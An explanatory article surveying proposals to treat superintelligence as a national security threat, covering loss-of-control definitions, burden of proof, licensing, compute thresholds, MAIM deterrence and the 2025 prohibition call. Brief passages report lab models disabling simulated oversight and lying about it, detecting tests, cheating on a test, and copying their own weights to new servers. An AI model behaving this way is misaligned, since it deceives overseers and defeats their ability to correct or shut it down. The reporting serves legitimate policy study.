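# Treating Superintelligence as a National Security Threat: Proposals That AI Developers Must Demonstrate Control

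## What superintelligence, control and the burden of proof mean

Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), is artificial intelligence that greatly exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks, from scientific research and programming to persuasion and military planning. Nobody has built such a system, though several of the largest AI companies say they intend to. Some lawmakers, former officials and researchers regard it as a threat to national security, including that of the country whose companies build it. Many of them conclude that before building or releasing such a system, a developer should have to show that people will keep control of it. Others want governments to ban superintelligence outright.

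Superintelligence is a level of ability above that of today's most capable general-purpose systems, called frontier models, and above artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for AI that outperforms people on most tasks. There is no agreed test for when a system has reached it. Legislators who want to regulate superintelligence therefore write their own definitions, which differ from bill to bill, or regulate its precursors, meaning resources, capabilities or research aims that bring it closer. One such precursor is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human help.

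### Control and alignment

Control is the ability of people to direct, correct, restrict and shut down an AI system, including when its behavior departs from what they intended. Loss of control occurs when a system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. Definitions differ on how severe the situation must be. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of scientists led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reserves the term for scenarios in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI uses a much lower threshold, under which people have lost control once they can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

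*Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a model that cheats on a test to get a high score. The European wording arguably covers this case because the user has failed to direct the model reliably, but the Safety Report's wording does not, because the user can take over again at once. The paper used the report's 2025 edition, which is close to the current one. A law requiring developers to rule out loss of control could therefore apply to products already on sale or to almost nothing that exists, depending on which wording its drafters used.

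They propose their own scale, which has three levels. "Deviation" covers harm that people can contain fairly easily, "bounded" loss of control covers great damage that they can contain only with difficulty, and "strict" loss of control means a permanent catastrophe such as human extinction. They set the boundary between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion of damage, adapted from an American government risk assessment. The evidence behind the scale is thin. In the 130 works they reviewed, only 12 passages described an outcome concretely enough to estimate its cost in dollars, and they used the same estimate to measure both how severe an event was and how hard it was to stop.

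Alignment, a different property from control, means that a system pursues the goals its developers and users intend. Training can fail to produce it without anyone noticing. In one experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned to reach a location instead of collecting the coin, and both goals had led to the same behavior during training.

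Evidence that an AI system has good goals does not show that people can stop it. A badly misaligned model is under control if it runs on an isolated machine with a working off switch. If a well-aligned model runs a power grid and people have no means of intervening, it is not under control. That arrangement is dangerous even if the alignment is perfect, because software can still break. Stix and colleagues call such failures "pure malfunctions" and expect them to occur now and then even if researchers solve alignment.

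Control can't be fully separated from alignment, though, because a misaligned system that is capable enough might defeat the controls. The Safety Report names three conditions for loss of control: the system has the capabilities to undermine oversight, it has a propensity to use them that way, and someone deploys it where it has the access to do so. Alignment research works on propensity, and control measures work mostly on access and oversight. In laboratory tests, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" have disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about it. Models also now regularly identify when they are being tested, so good behavior in tests is weaker evidence of how they will behave elsewhere. Experts disagree about how much this matters. Some think that AI will never acquire the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will detect problems in time,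 while others consider extinction a plausible outcome.

### What a security classification changes

Governments usually leave product safety to a ministry of commerce, health or consumer affairs, which publishes its rules and defends them in open court. Once a government treats a product as a national security threat, defense and interior ministries, intelligence services and the head of government's security staff take a leading role. Many of the AI proposals are modeled on the treatment of nuclear weapons. The bill by the American senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, for instance, would have loss-of-control risk evaluated by the Department of Energy, which maintains the country's nuclear warheads.

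No single legal act switches the security powers on. In the United States each comes from its own statute, with its own conditions:

- Secrecy. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 makes information about the design of nuclear weapons secret from the moment it exists, even if a private researcher produced it. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government stop an inventor from publishing a patent application.
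- Export controls. The Commerce Department can require a license before anyone sends listed goods, software or technical knowledge abroad.
- Inspection. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at power plants. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, propose auditors on the same model inside AI companies, with privileged access to security-relevant information.
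- Emergency orders. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 a president can block transactions after declaring an emergency, but only over a threat that comes wholly or in large part from abroad. That fits a rival state's AI better than an American company that loses control of its own.
- Criminal penalties. A willful breach of the export rules can bring up to 20 years in prison, where a breach of ordinary product rules more often ends in a fine or a recall.

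Very little of this system was designed for AI that escapes human control. Wasil and colleagues found no mention of AI risk in the government's National Preparedness Report and asked for a clearer division of duties among agencies. Two years later, Goldstein wrote in *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control* that there were still no federal reporting or disclosure standards for AI safety, and that the industry in essence assessed its own safety.

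Treating superintelligence as a national security threat also makes it harder for outsiders to verify that developers can control it, because the secrecy that keeps dangerous knowledge from rivals also keeps the developer's evidence from independent scientists. If only a security service can check a claim of control, the public has to take it on trust.

### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof determines whether the developer must show that a system is safe, as with medicines, or the regulator must show that it is dangerous, as with most software.

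An American company may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. The company tests the drug at its own expense, first in animals and then in people, usually in three phases of human trials. It must show that the drug is safe for its intended use. Since 1962, the law has also required "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that the drug works. The FDA can refuse approval without proving that the drug is harmful, so a drug with ambiguous trial results stays off the market.

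A company can sell a new photo-editing program without any agency reviewing it first. If the program leaks customers' pictures, the Federal Trade Commission may sue, but it has to prove its case, and an injured customer has to show that the program was at fault. If the evidence of harm is ambiguous, the program stays on sale. Software inside a pacemaker or an airliner is an exception because it falls under the rules for those products.

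Nuclear plants and aircraft follow the same pattern as medicines. In the United States, operating a nuclear plant requires a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the applicant must first submit a safety analysis that satisfies the commission. An aircraft manufacturer needs a type certificate before an airliner carries passengers, and must show that a catastrophic failure is extremely improbable, which engineers commonly read as less than once in a billion flight hours.

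Who bears the burden of proof matters most when nobody knows whether a system can be controlled, which is normally the case for advanced AI. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that a system will avoid specific harmful behaviors, whereas mature safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical reliability thresholds. AI has no equivalent of aviation's billion-flight-hour standard. Requiring developers to meet a high standard of proof would therefore amount to a ban for now, while putting the burden on regulators would let almost everything go ahead.

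There are decent arguments for and against putting the burden of proof on developers. Developers know how they trained a model and what went wrong, and much of that information is proprietary, so they can produce the evidence far more cheaply than a regulator can. Lawsuits are also a poor remedy for harm that cannot be undone. But proof takes time and money, which large firms can spare more easily than small ones, and people who would have benefited from a delayed system bear a loss that courts will not count. The Safety Report calls this an "evidence dilemma", in which early rules may be useless or harmful and late ones may come after the damage.

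### Four designs

The proposals combine four basic designs. One is licensing on proof, which applies the rule for medicines to AI, so that training or releasing a system is illegal until an authority permits it. The developer would have to provide a demonstration of control, which is evidence and argument to show someone outside the development team that the system will remain under control. This could perhaps be a safety case, the structured safety argument used in other hazardous industries. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) outlines a similar regime, in which only developers who submit to oversight may train potentially risky frontier systems, and suggests offering access to the newest chips as an incentive to join.

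A prohibition bans the activity regardless of what evidence the developer offers, until lawmakers change the rule. The state does not have to judge safety evidence that nobody yet knows how to judge. But the ban must define the activity clearly enough for a prosecutor to prove a violation, and superintelligence has no definition that clear.

Testing by a government or an independent body means that the developer is not the one examining its own system. The result is not binding unless the law attaches a consequence to failure, and what the testers can find depends heavily on their access. METR, a California nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent four researchers into the AI company Anthropic for 11 weeks in 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company had the right to redact non-public information and removed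 most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative, on the ground that it could speed up other developers. Such access still depends on company policy, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out.

The remaining design lets development proceed, but the developer, the state or both keep the power to shut the system down. It requires the least evidence in advance and relies most on the shutdown working later. One weak point is that the system could be copied, and a shutdown order can reach only the copies whose locations are known. In at least one laboratory study, researchers presented a model with code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) as its own, and the model moved them to new servers. The Safety Report adds that today's models cannot reliably carry out the steps needed for real self-replication.

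### Why laws count training compute

Each of these designs must define which systems it covers. Most lawmakers have settled on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). It can be roughly estimated by multiplying the number of adjustable values in the model by the number of word fragments in its training data, then by six. By this estimate, training a model with 100 billion adjustable values on 15 trillion word fragments takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the 10^25 threshold in the European Union's AI Act. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which his successor revoked, set its threshold at 10^26.

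Some proposals also limit how fast a computing cluster can run. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) cites figures such as 10^20 operations per second. At full use, a cluster with that capacity would reach the European threshold in about 28 hours.

Training compute is at best a proxy for danger. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes useful thresholds as compromises between what ought to attract scrutiny and what a regulator can measure. One advantage of compute is that a developer can estimate it before training starts, when no one can yet test the model. A compute threshold also exempts nearly everyone else, since only a few companies can afford runs of this size. Regulators can use compute thresholds for both licensing and prohibition. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which name figures.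 Two of those four would regulate training above 10^25 FLOP and prohibit it above 10^27. The strictest on training size would begin supervision at 10^22 and prohibit training at 10^24.

According to *The Closing Window* (2026), compute thresholds work only if dangerous models need large, monitored clusters and models below the threshold stay harmless. Both conditions are weakening. Better algorithms get more ability out of the same compute, and developers may learn to spread one training run over many small sites. They can also let a finished model compute for longer on each question, and *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that no existing threshold regime attaches an obligation to that kind of use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that no regime has an independent technical means of verifying the compute figures that developers report. The usual response is to keep the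 threshold as a first filter and add evaluations of what the model can do.

### Why the question is pressing in late 2026

AI systems now work alone for much longer than they did a year ago. METR's standard measure, the 50% time horizon, is the length of software task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing a press report, gives the figures from METR's November update as about a working week for the best models, with a doubling every 3.6 months. Performance on real work appears weaker. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates from company data that at 80% reliability the models manage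 tasks of about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google. METR also had models design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But AI models already help develop their successors faster. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with AI responsible for most of the acceleration by October 2026 and human researchers still in charge. If the 3.6-month doubling holds, the length of task will grow about tenfold in a year, while major legislation typically takes several years.

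## The Superintelligence Strategy paper of 2025: AI as a threat between states

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a defense policy for superintelligence, and reason about advanced AI much as Cold War strategists reasoned about the atomic bomb. A state that alone possessed superintelligence might design weapons faster than others could counter them, and might even neutralize other countries' nuclear arsenals. Rivals who foresaw this might go to war to prevent it. Less capable systems are dangerous too, because they could give small groups the skills of an expert hacker or virologist.

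*Superintelligence Strategy* rejects three other strategies. It argues that leaving AI alone is not a credible security policy. A moratorium would require states to verify each other's compliance, which they can't yet do reliably. A crash program by one government to build superintelligence first would be impossible to hide, and rivals would respond to it as a threat.

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz regards the last two as conventional policy. Nonproliferation means keeping the most capable AI away from terrorists and criminals. Governments would track advanced chips much as they track the ingredients of nuclear weapons, for instance with firmware that reports a chip's location. Companies would guard their model weights against theft. Competitiveness means making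 more chips at home, building military drones and letting in more foreign AI scientists.

### The argument for deterrence

Deterrence is the unconventional part of the strategy. Hendrycks and colleagues call their version Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return.

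The argument assumes that sole possession of superintelligence would let one state dominate all the others. The others could not rely on its promises. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) write in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, that Russia would take no comfort from an American assurance of peaceful use. Rivals would therefore rather wreck the project than let it finish. If they can, a government considering such a project must expect to lose it, and so has a reason to hold back. In its simplest form, this arrangement needs no treaty.

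The sabotage would follow an escalation ladder, a series of increasingly severe steps that gives the other side a chance to back down. The steps run from spying through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centers, and finally to wider hostilities. The paper proposes "intelligence recursion", its name for recursive self-improvement, as the trigger. To prevent accidents, states would tell each other what they would respond to and how, build data centers far from cities, and allow inspections that can distinguish data centers used to pursue superintelligence from those running consumer chatbots.

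Some critics objected that MAIM lacks features that made nuclear deterrence work, such as assured retaliation and a known attacker. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM needs neither, because states would strike before the danger arrives. They compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear program. This answers the objection but makes the doctrine less reassuring, because preemption may require real attacks, perhaps repeated ones, while nuclear deterrence works when nobody fires.

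MAIM also imposes a burden of proof. A state has to convince its rivals that it is not attempting a recursion. Each rival decides for itself what evidence is sufficient, and may sabotage the state's AI projects if it is not convinced.

### Seeing a project and stopping it

For any of this to work, rivals must notice a project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja think they can, because frontier data centers cost billions of dollars and give off too much heat to be easily put underground, and because security at most AI companies is lax enough for a well-funded intelligence service to get in.

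Jason Ross Arnold disagrees in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Spies can count chips and data centers, but progress also comes from better algorithms, which they can't see from outside. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior officials in Washington in January 2025 when it released R1, a model built with far less hardware than comparable American models. The United States might mistakenly sabotage an ordinary Chinese cloud-computing service because China was stockpiling chips for it, or might miss a new model design that puts China ahead. Arnold also counts at least a dozen American companies and laboratories working on frontier models, many at several sites, which gives spies more places to watch.

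The trigger may be hard to recognize. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of advanced AI, argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that AI will take over AI research gradually, without a clear moment at which a rival could say the line had been crossed. METR's 2026 assessment of Anthropic, which puts the company well on the way to that line but not over it, supports this. MIRI also considers the plan circular, because the threat of sabotage is supposed to win the right to inspect, but a state can't credibly threaten to punish what it needs inspections to detect.

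Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most forecasts a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to act. They add that deterrence can tolerate vague limits. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tried to find out. But a power grid failure is obvious to everyone, while few people outside a company would notice that its research had become fully automatic. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that poor visibility is a danger of the race itself and would exist without MAIM. That's fair, but MAIM still depends on visibility, because states that can't see each other's projects will attack too early or too late.

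Rivals who detect a project must also be able to stop it, and the evidence suggests that sabotage mostly delays projects. A country that is six months ahead and loses three months to sabotage still finishes first. Developers monitor training runs and save copies along the way, so after an attack they can return to the last good one. MIRI cites Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, which probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have reached. The analyst who wrote the MIRI essay had also seen tabletop exercises in which players representing the United States and China sabotaged each other's AI projects. The attacks slowed both sides without stopping either, though the analyst calls this a limited sample.

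Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a delay can still be useful, because a state that expects sabotage must divert money from research to protection. But that protection, once built, weakens the deterrent. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a regime of threatened sabotage largely requires security within a narrow range, strong enough to keep the technology from terrorists but weak enough for foreign governments to see in and interfere. The nonproliferation part of *Superintelligence Strategy* calls for stronger security, while the deterrence part needs security to stay weak. The two aims are partly compatible, since a data center can guard its files well and still be exposed to a missile, but a missile may then be the only threat left. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which is sympathetic to deterrence, describes that outcome as dangerously unstable.

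### Whether anyone would believe the threat

Mowshowitz points out that deterrence would require each government to be confident that a rival takes superintelligence seriously, that the rival would attack to prevent it, and that the attack would either succeed or lead to total war. The record on nuclear weapons is not encouraging, since North Korea bet correctly that nobody would go far enough to stop it from getting them. Critics including Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, doubt that governments have the foresight to act in time. Hendrycks and Khoja consider this doubt naive, because intelligence services routinely spy on rivals and prepare cyberattacks.

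A more damaging criticism comes from three analysts at the RAND Corporation, an American research organization that helped develop nuclear strategy. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) observe that a state loses about as much by halting its own project as by having it sabotaged, because it loses the program either way. The threat of sabotage therefore gives it little reason to stop voluntarily.

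As a rough calculation, suppose that a project costs *c*, that success is worth *V*, and that sabotage succeeds with probability *p* and destroys only the project. Going ahead has a positive expected value as long as (1 − *p*)*V* is greater than *c*. If a government values world dominance at a hundred times the cost of the project, sabotage has to succeed more than 99% of the time to make the project a bad bet. Governments that dislike risk would be deterred at lower success rates, as MIRI acknowledges. If sabotage isn't reliable enough to deter a government, the attacker has to threaten something worse than the loss of the project, such as strikes on targets unrelated to AI, which makes war more likely.

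Hendrycks and Khoja accept that some state might press on regardless, but say MAIM would still be useful if it steered that state away from the riskiest methods, especially recursion, and revealed that state's intentions to everyone else. This claim is more modest and more plausible than the claim that MAIM would prevent superintelligence. MIRI raises an awkward question for both sides of this argument by asking why, if states have such strong reasons to sabotage each other's AI, nobody had observed them doing it by 2025, apart from export controls on chips.

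Several critics share MAIM's aim but propose different methods. MIRI wants limits to apply much earlier, when advanced chips are manufactured or concentrated in data centers, because spies would have something to count at those stages. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, prefers mutual restraint and reassurance to threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose nearly the opposite of MAIM. They want to make the AI industry more resilient so that an attack on it would achieve less and be less tempting, whereas MAIM depends on each side's projects remaining vulnerable.

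### Three threats under one name

"National security" covers three different dangers in this debate. People may misuse AI, for instance to make a virus or shut down a hospital's computers. A rival state may use superintelligence to dominate others. The AI itself may also act against everyone, including the state that built it. *Superintelligence Strategy* discusses all three and notes that they reinforce each other, since a government that fears losing to a rival will accept a higher risk of losing control.

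They require different evidence, however. If an American company proved beyond doubt that its superintelligence would obey its operators, that would settle the worry that the system might turn on them. It would do little about misuse unless the operators also restricted what customers could ask for. The proof would alarm Beijing, because rivals fear a superintelligence that reliably follows American orders. MAIM mainly addresses the fear of domination, so it does not require developers to demonstrate control, a demand that comes from people who regard the system itself as the danger.

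Des Browne, a former British defence secretary who later worked on nuclear disarmament, argues that a superintelligence would be a threat actor in its own right, a term that security services normally use for hostile states and criminal groups. In *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a 2026 guest commentary for the British defence research institute RUSI, he describes a nuclear weapon as an instrument that can't improve itself, copy itself or resist being switched off. He argues that a superintelligence could do all three. Other people in the security world still think of AI as an instrument. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) quotes a former cyber intelligence operator who said that superintelligence will "be a weapon for all intents and purposes".

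If Browne is right, deterrence is much less effective against AI. It works on governments because they weigh consequences, and nobody knows how to threaten software that has escaped its operators. Physical custody, the main way of controlling warheads, is also less effective when the weapon can copy itself. His three properties are still predictions, though, and any AI system needs chips and electricity, which people can cut off if they can find the system.

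Browne concludes that Britain should ban the development of superintelligence within its borders and then build a coalition of states to ban it everywhere. He had already signed the 2025 statement calling for a prohibition. He says the British government's AI Security Institute can't protect the country because it tests models only when companies agree.

### One classification, opposite policies

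Harris and Harris have much the same fears but propose nearly the opposite policy. They run Gladstone AI, a firm that advises on AI and security, and spent a year studying how the United States might build superintelligence itself. They interviewed more than 100 people, including AI researchers, former special forces operators and constitutional lawyers. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had already called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence.

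They base their case on the belief that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company, so China's government may obtain American advances through theft before the U.S. government sees them. They argue that the United States has no lead over China until those companies are secure. A national project would need a new, heavily protected data center drawing about a gigawatt of power, fewer Chinese components, and an intelligence operation to disrupt similar projects abroad. It would also need a chain of command like the one for nuclear weapons, so that no single person or group could use the system unchecked.

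Many of Harris and Harris's sources are anonymous and parts of the report are blacked out, so the claim about total penetration is hard to check. They also cite public cases, including a former Google engineer who took AI trade secrets to Chinese firms. But the evidence supports better security more than it supports a race. Someone who wanted to slow AI down would also want the model weights protected, and Harris and Harris say the country could adopt many of their measures without a national project. They also concede that superintelligence may be impossible to control, and that this should weigh heavily in national strategy. Under their plan, the project would assess control techniques as it went along, balancing this against the need for speed.

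*Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), an AI Frontiers essay based on work by the research group Convergence Analysis, uses the premise of such a project to argue against it. If superintelligence would give its owner decisive military power, a country racing to build it must avoid provoking an attack by a nuclear-armed rival, solve the problem of control quickly, and survive as a democracy while a small group holds more power than the army, Congress and the courts. The essay calls this the Manhattan Trap.

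*Superintelligence Strategy* bases its way out of a race on a distinction from game theory. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a "trust dilemma", both sides prefer mutual restraint, and each races only if it thinks the other is racing. The paper argues that the United States and China face a trust dilemma, so even imperfect checks on each other could be enough. Whether this is right depends on what the winner of a race can expect. Even against a rival that holds back, racing is the better choice if the winner would probably keep control and rule unchallenged, but not if it would probably be attacked or lose control.

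The essay is weaker on how to tell that a race is under way. It predicts that a superintelligence project will stand out from ordinary AI development, but the companies that say they want to build superintelligence also sell chatbots and coding tools, and they use the same training runs for both purposes. Arnold's objections to MAIM apply here, since mutual restraint also requires each side to see what the other is doing.

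ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, goes further in its *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025), a submission to the American government. It argues that superintelligence would threaten the existence of the United States from the moment of its creation, whoever created it. On this view, an American superintelligence would be as bad for Americans as a Chinese one, so the United States would gain nothing by building it first.

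The submission proposes both licensing and prohibition. A developer would need a license to train any model above 10^25 FLOP. The application would have to include a plan for managing the risks, with procedures for shutting the system down. Data centers capable of more than 10^17 operations per second would also need a license. This threshold is low, since a data center of that size would take about three years to perform 10^25 operations. A regulator could order the shutdown of dangerous models. Developers would also have to make a "robust safety case" for a model's worrying capabilities, showing that the model remains predictable and controllable. Systems that surpass human intelligence in general tasks would be forbidden outright, whatever their safety case.

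Treating superintelligence as a national security threat doesn't determine what a government should do about it. Gladstone, the Manhattan Trap essay and ControlAI all treat the technology as potentially decisive and its control as an unsolved problem. They differ on the odds of solving that problem in time, and on whether a country should start building before it knows whether control is achievable.

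In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) takes no position on whether a state should run such a project, but proposes ways to make one safer. At set checkpoints, the project's scientists would have to make an affirmative case for safety before moving to the next stage. A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, could refuse permission to train a new model. This would put the burden of proof on the developer even when the developer is the government. The board would need considerable independence to use that power, since it would be telling a president to stop in the middle of a race.

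### Secrecy, haste and inspection

One objection to all of these proposals is that once officials describe AI as a decisive weapon, they have reasons to hurry and to hide what they are doing, which makes the technology harder to control. The Manhattan Trap essay makes this argument about a state project. Governments in a race would be under pressure to cut corners on safety, and military secrecy would prevent the open research that hard technical problems usually need. The public might learn what had happened only after a new center of power was in place.

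Harris and Harris want the government to study whether superintelligence can be controlled, and on the same page they warn that the race is already on. Arnold expects states that fear sabotage to become secretive too, hiding their progress and spreading false information about it, which would make their rivals more nervous.

A reasonable reply is that security institutions also know more than anyone else about checking on dangerous technology in the hands of people they don't trust. *Superintelligence Strategy* draws on several precedents. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries let each other's aircraft photograph their territory. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited defenses so that each superpower stayed vulnerable to the other. The Nunn-Lugar program paid to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons after the Cold War, and the International Atomic Energy Agency keeps cameras in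 nuclear plants. Hastings-Woodhouse adds the example of CRITIC, a system for urgent warnings that the American government set up in 1959. Within a year, it had cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. An AI project that discovered a dangerous ability in its own model would need a similar warning system.

These precedents are better evidence that states can inspect each other than that they can judge control of an AI system. Inspectors can count missiles or check the seal on a container of uranium, and the same skills would help them count chips and establish whether a rival is building something large. But arms inspectors have no experience of judging whether an AI system will go on obeying its operators. The agreements were also fragile. The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and from Open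 Skies in 2020.

It may be possible to use the expertise of the military and the intelligence agencies without putting them in charge of supervising AI companies. ControlAI wants an independent regulator, led by commissioners from both parties, that would take their advice and keep the president informed. It recommends against putting the regulator inside the military or the intelligence agencies, because the legal limits on their dealings with Americans would make it harder to supervise American companies.

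## The 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until control is shown, and a draft treaty

On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published a one-sentence statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it "safely and controllably", and until the public strongly supports going ahead. Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* begins its history of such statements with FLI's open letter of March 2023, which asked for a six-month pause in training the largest models. That pause would have expired regardless of what anyone had learned, while the 2025 prohibition sets a burden of proof, because it would continue until someone showed that its conditions were met.

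The signers agree on little else. FLI's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), names the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, President Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, and Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff. By late July 2026, the *Statement on Superintelligence* web page showed 71,390 signatures.

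The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not sign the 2025 call. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) points out that all three had signed a 2023 statement that AI poses a risk of extinction. People who build these systems while fearing them often say that others would go ahead anyway. Elon Musk has given roughly this reason for taking part in the race, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), a draft treaty by researchers at MIRI. A prohibition that bound everyone would remove that excuse, but it would not answer the objection of Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House, that the call was too vague for anyone to turn into policy.

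FLI also released a poll of 2,000 American adults. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that 64% wanted work on superhuman AI either suspended until proven safe or banned outright, and only 5% supported the current unregulated development. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. The poll doesn't quite support that, because someone can want more regulation and still want their country to develop superintelligence first.

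The signers also disagree about what they have asked for. Russell says the call is not a ban in the usual sense, only a demand for adequate safety measures. Bengio wants systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people", including through malicious use, which is a much higher standard than control. Jon Wolfsthal, who worked on nuclear policy in the Obama White House, would forbid release until developers and their funders know that the system can't escape human control, and he is the only one of the three who specifies who must know.

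### Why developers should carry the burden

In most industries, regulators learn from accidents. After a plane crash, for example, investigators find the fault and the airline replaces the faulty part in its other planes. Scher and colleagues argue that this stops working once an AI system is capable enough to take over. Researchers can test their methods repeatedly on weaker systems, but they get only one chance to find out whether those methods work on a system that could defeat them.

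A milder kind of irreversibility already exists, because no government can recall a model's weights once they are published. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and had published the weights of many of them. If a regulator had to prove that a model was dangerous before restricting it, the weights might be on thousands of private computers before the proof was finished.

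Developers also hold most of the evidence, but a regulator would want some that nobody has. Aguirre compares reading a model's weights to discerning thoughts by looking at a brain. A company could hand over every file it owns and still be unable to explain why its model behaves as it does. Putting the burden of proof on developers gives them a reason to find out, whereas they would benefit from not knowing if the burden were on regulators.

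Developers also stand to gain from going ahead. Aguirre describes the prize as a significant share of the world's annual economic output of about $100 trillion, while much of the risk falls on people who own no stock in the companies. A signer similarly argues in *The perpetual technological cage* that without a global consensus, everyone will share the risks but not the benefits. Damages after the fact can't correct this imbalance, because a company can pay no more than it owns and nobody would be left to sue after an extinction. This conflict of interest is also a reason to have someone other than the developers judge the evidence they produce.

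### Proof, judges and the cost of waiting

One objection to requiring developers to show control is that tests cover a finite number of situations, so they can't prove that a system will never escape control. Aguirre answers that a guarantee should consist of the probability of a given failure and a reason to believe that estimate, as in aviation.

That answers the logical objection, but the practical one is harder. To be 95% confident that a system disobeys a shutdown order less than once in a million times, a regulator would need about three million tests without a failure, by a standard statistical rule. The tests would also have to resemble real use, and today's models can often detect when they are being tested. Aguirre hopes for mathematical proof instead. Programmers can already prove certain properties of short programs, and he expects AI to extend this to longer ones, perhaps including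 a proof that people can shut the system down. Such a proof would cover only the software and the programmers' assumptions about its surroundings, so it would not prevent the system from persuading its operator to leave it running.

As Russell says, the statement's wording allows the prohibition to be lifted. But critics are right that its immediate effect would be a ban, because no developer could yet meet a demanding standard.

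Another objection is that the statement doesn't specify who would decide whether there is a "consensus". In one survey cited by Scher and colleagues, 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. The statement doesn't specify how far that share would have to fall, or whether the views of AI company employees would count. "Public buy-in" is just as vague. It could mean a poll, a legislative vote or a referendum, in one country or in all of them.

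A statement short enough for people as different as a bishop and a computer scientist to sign can't settle such questions, but more detailed proposals do specify who would decide. Aguirre would have national authorities approve safety cases and would require an international agreement to lift the strictest limits. Scher and colleagues would leave the decision to governments, starting with the United States and China. They suggest conditions such as a field of alignment research with a record of years of successful predictions and fixes, a consensus that its methods work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. This makes clear who decides, but it also lets either government keep the prohibition in place for reasons unrelated to science.

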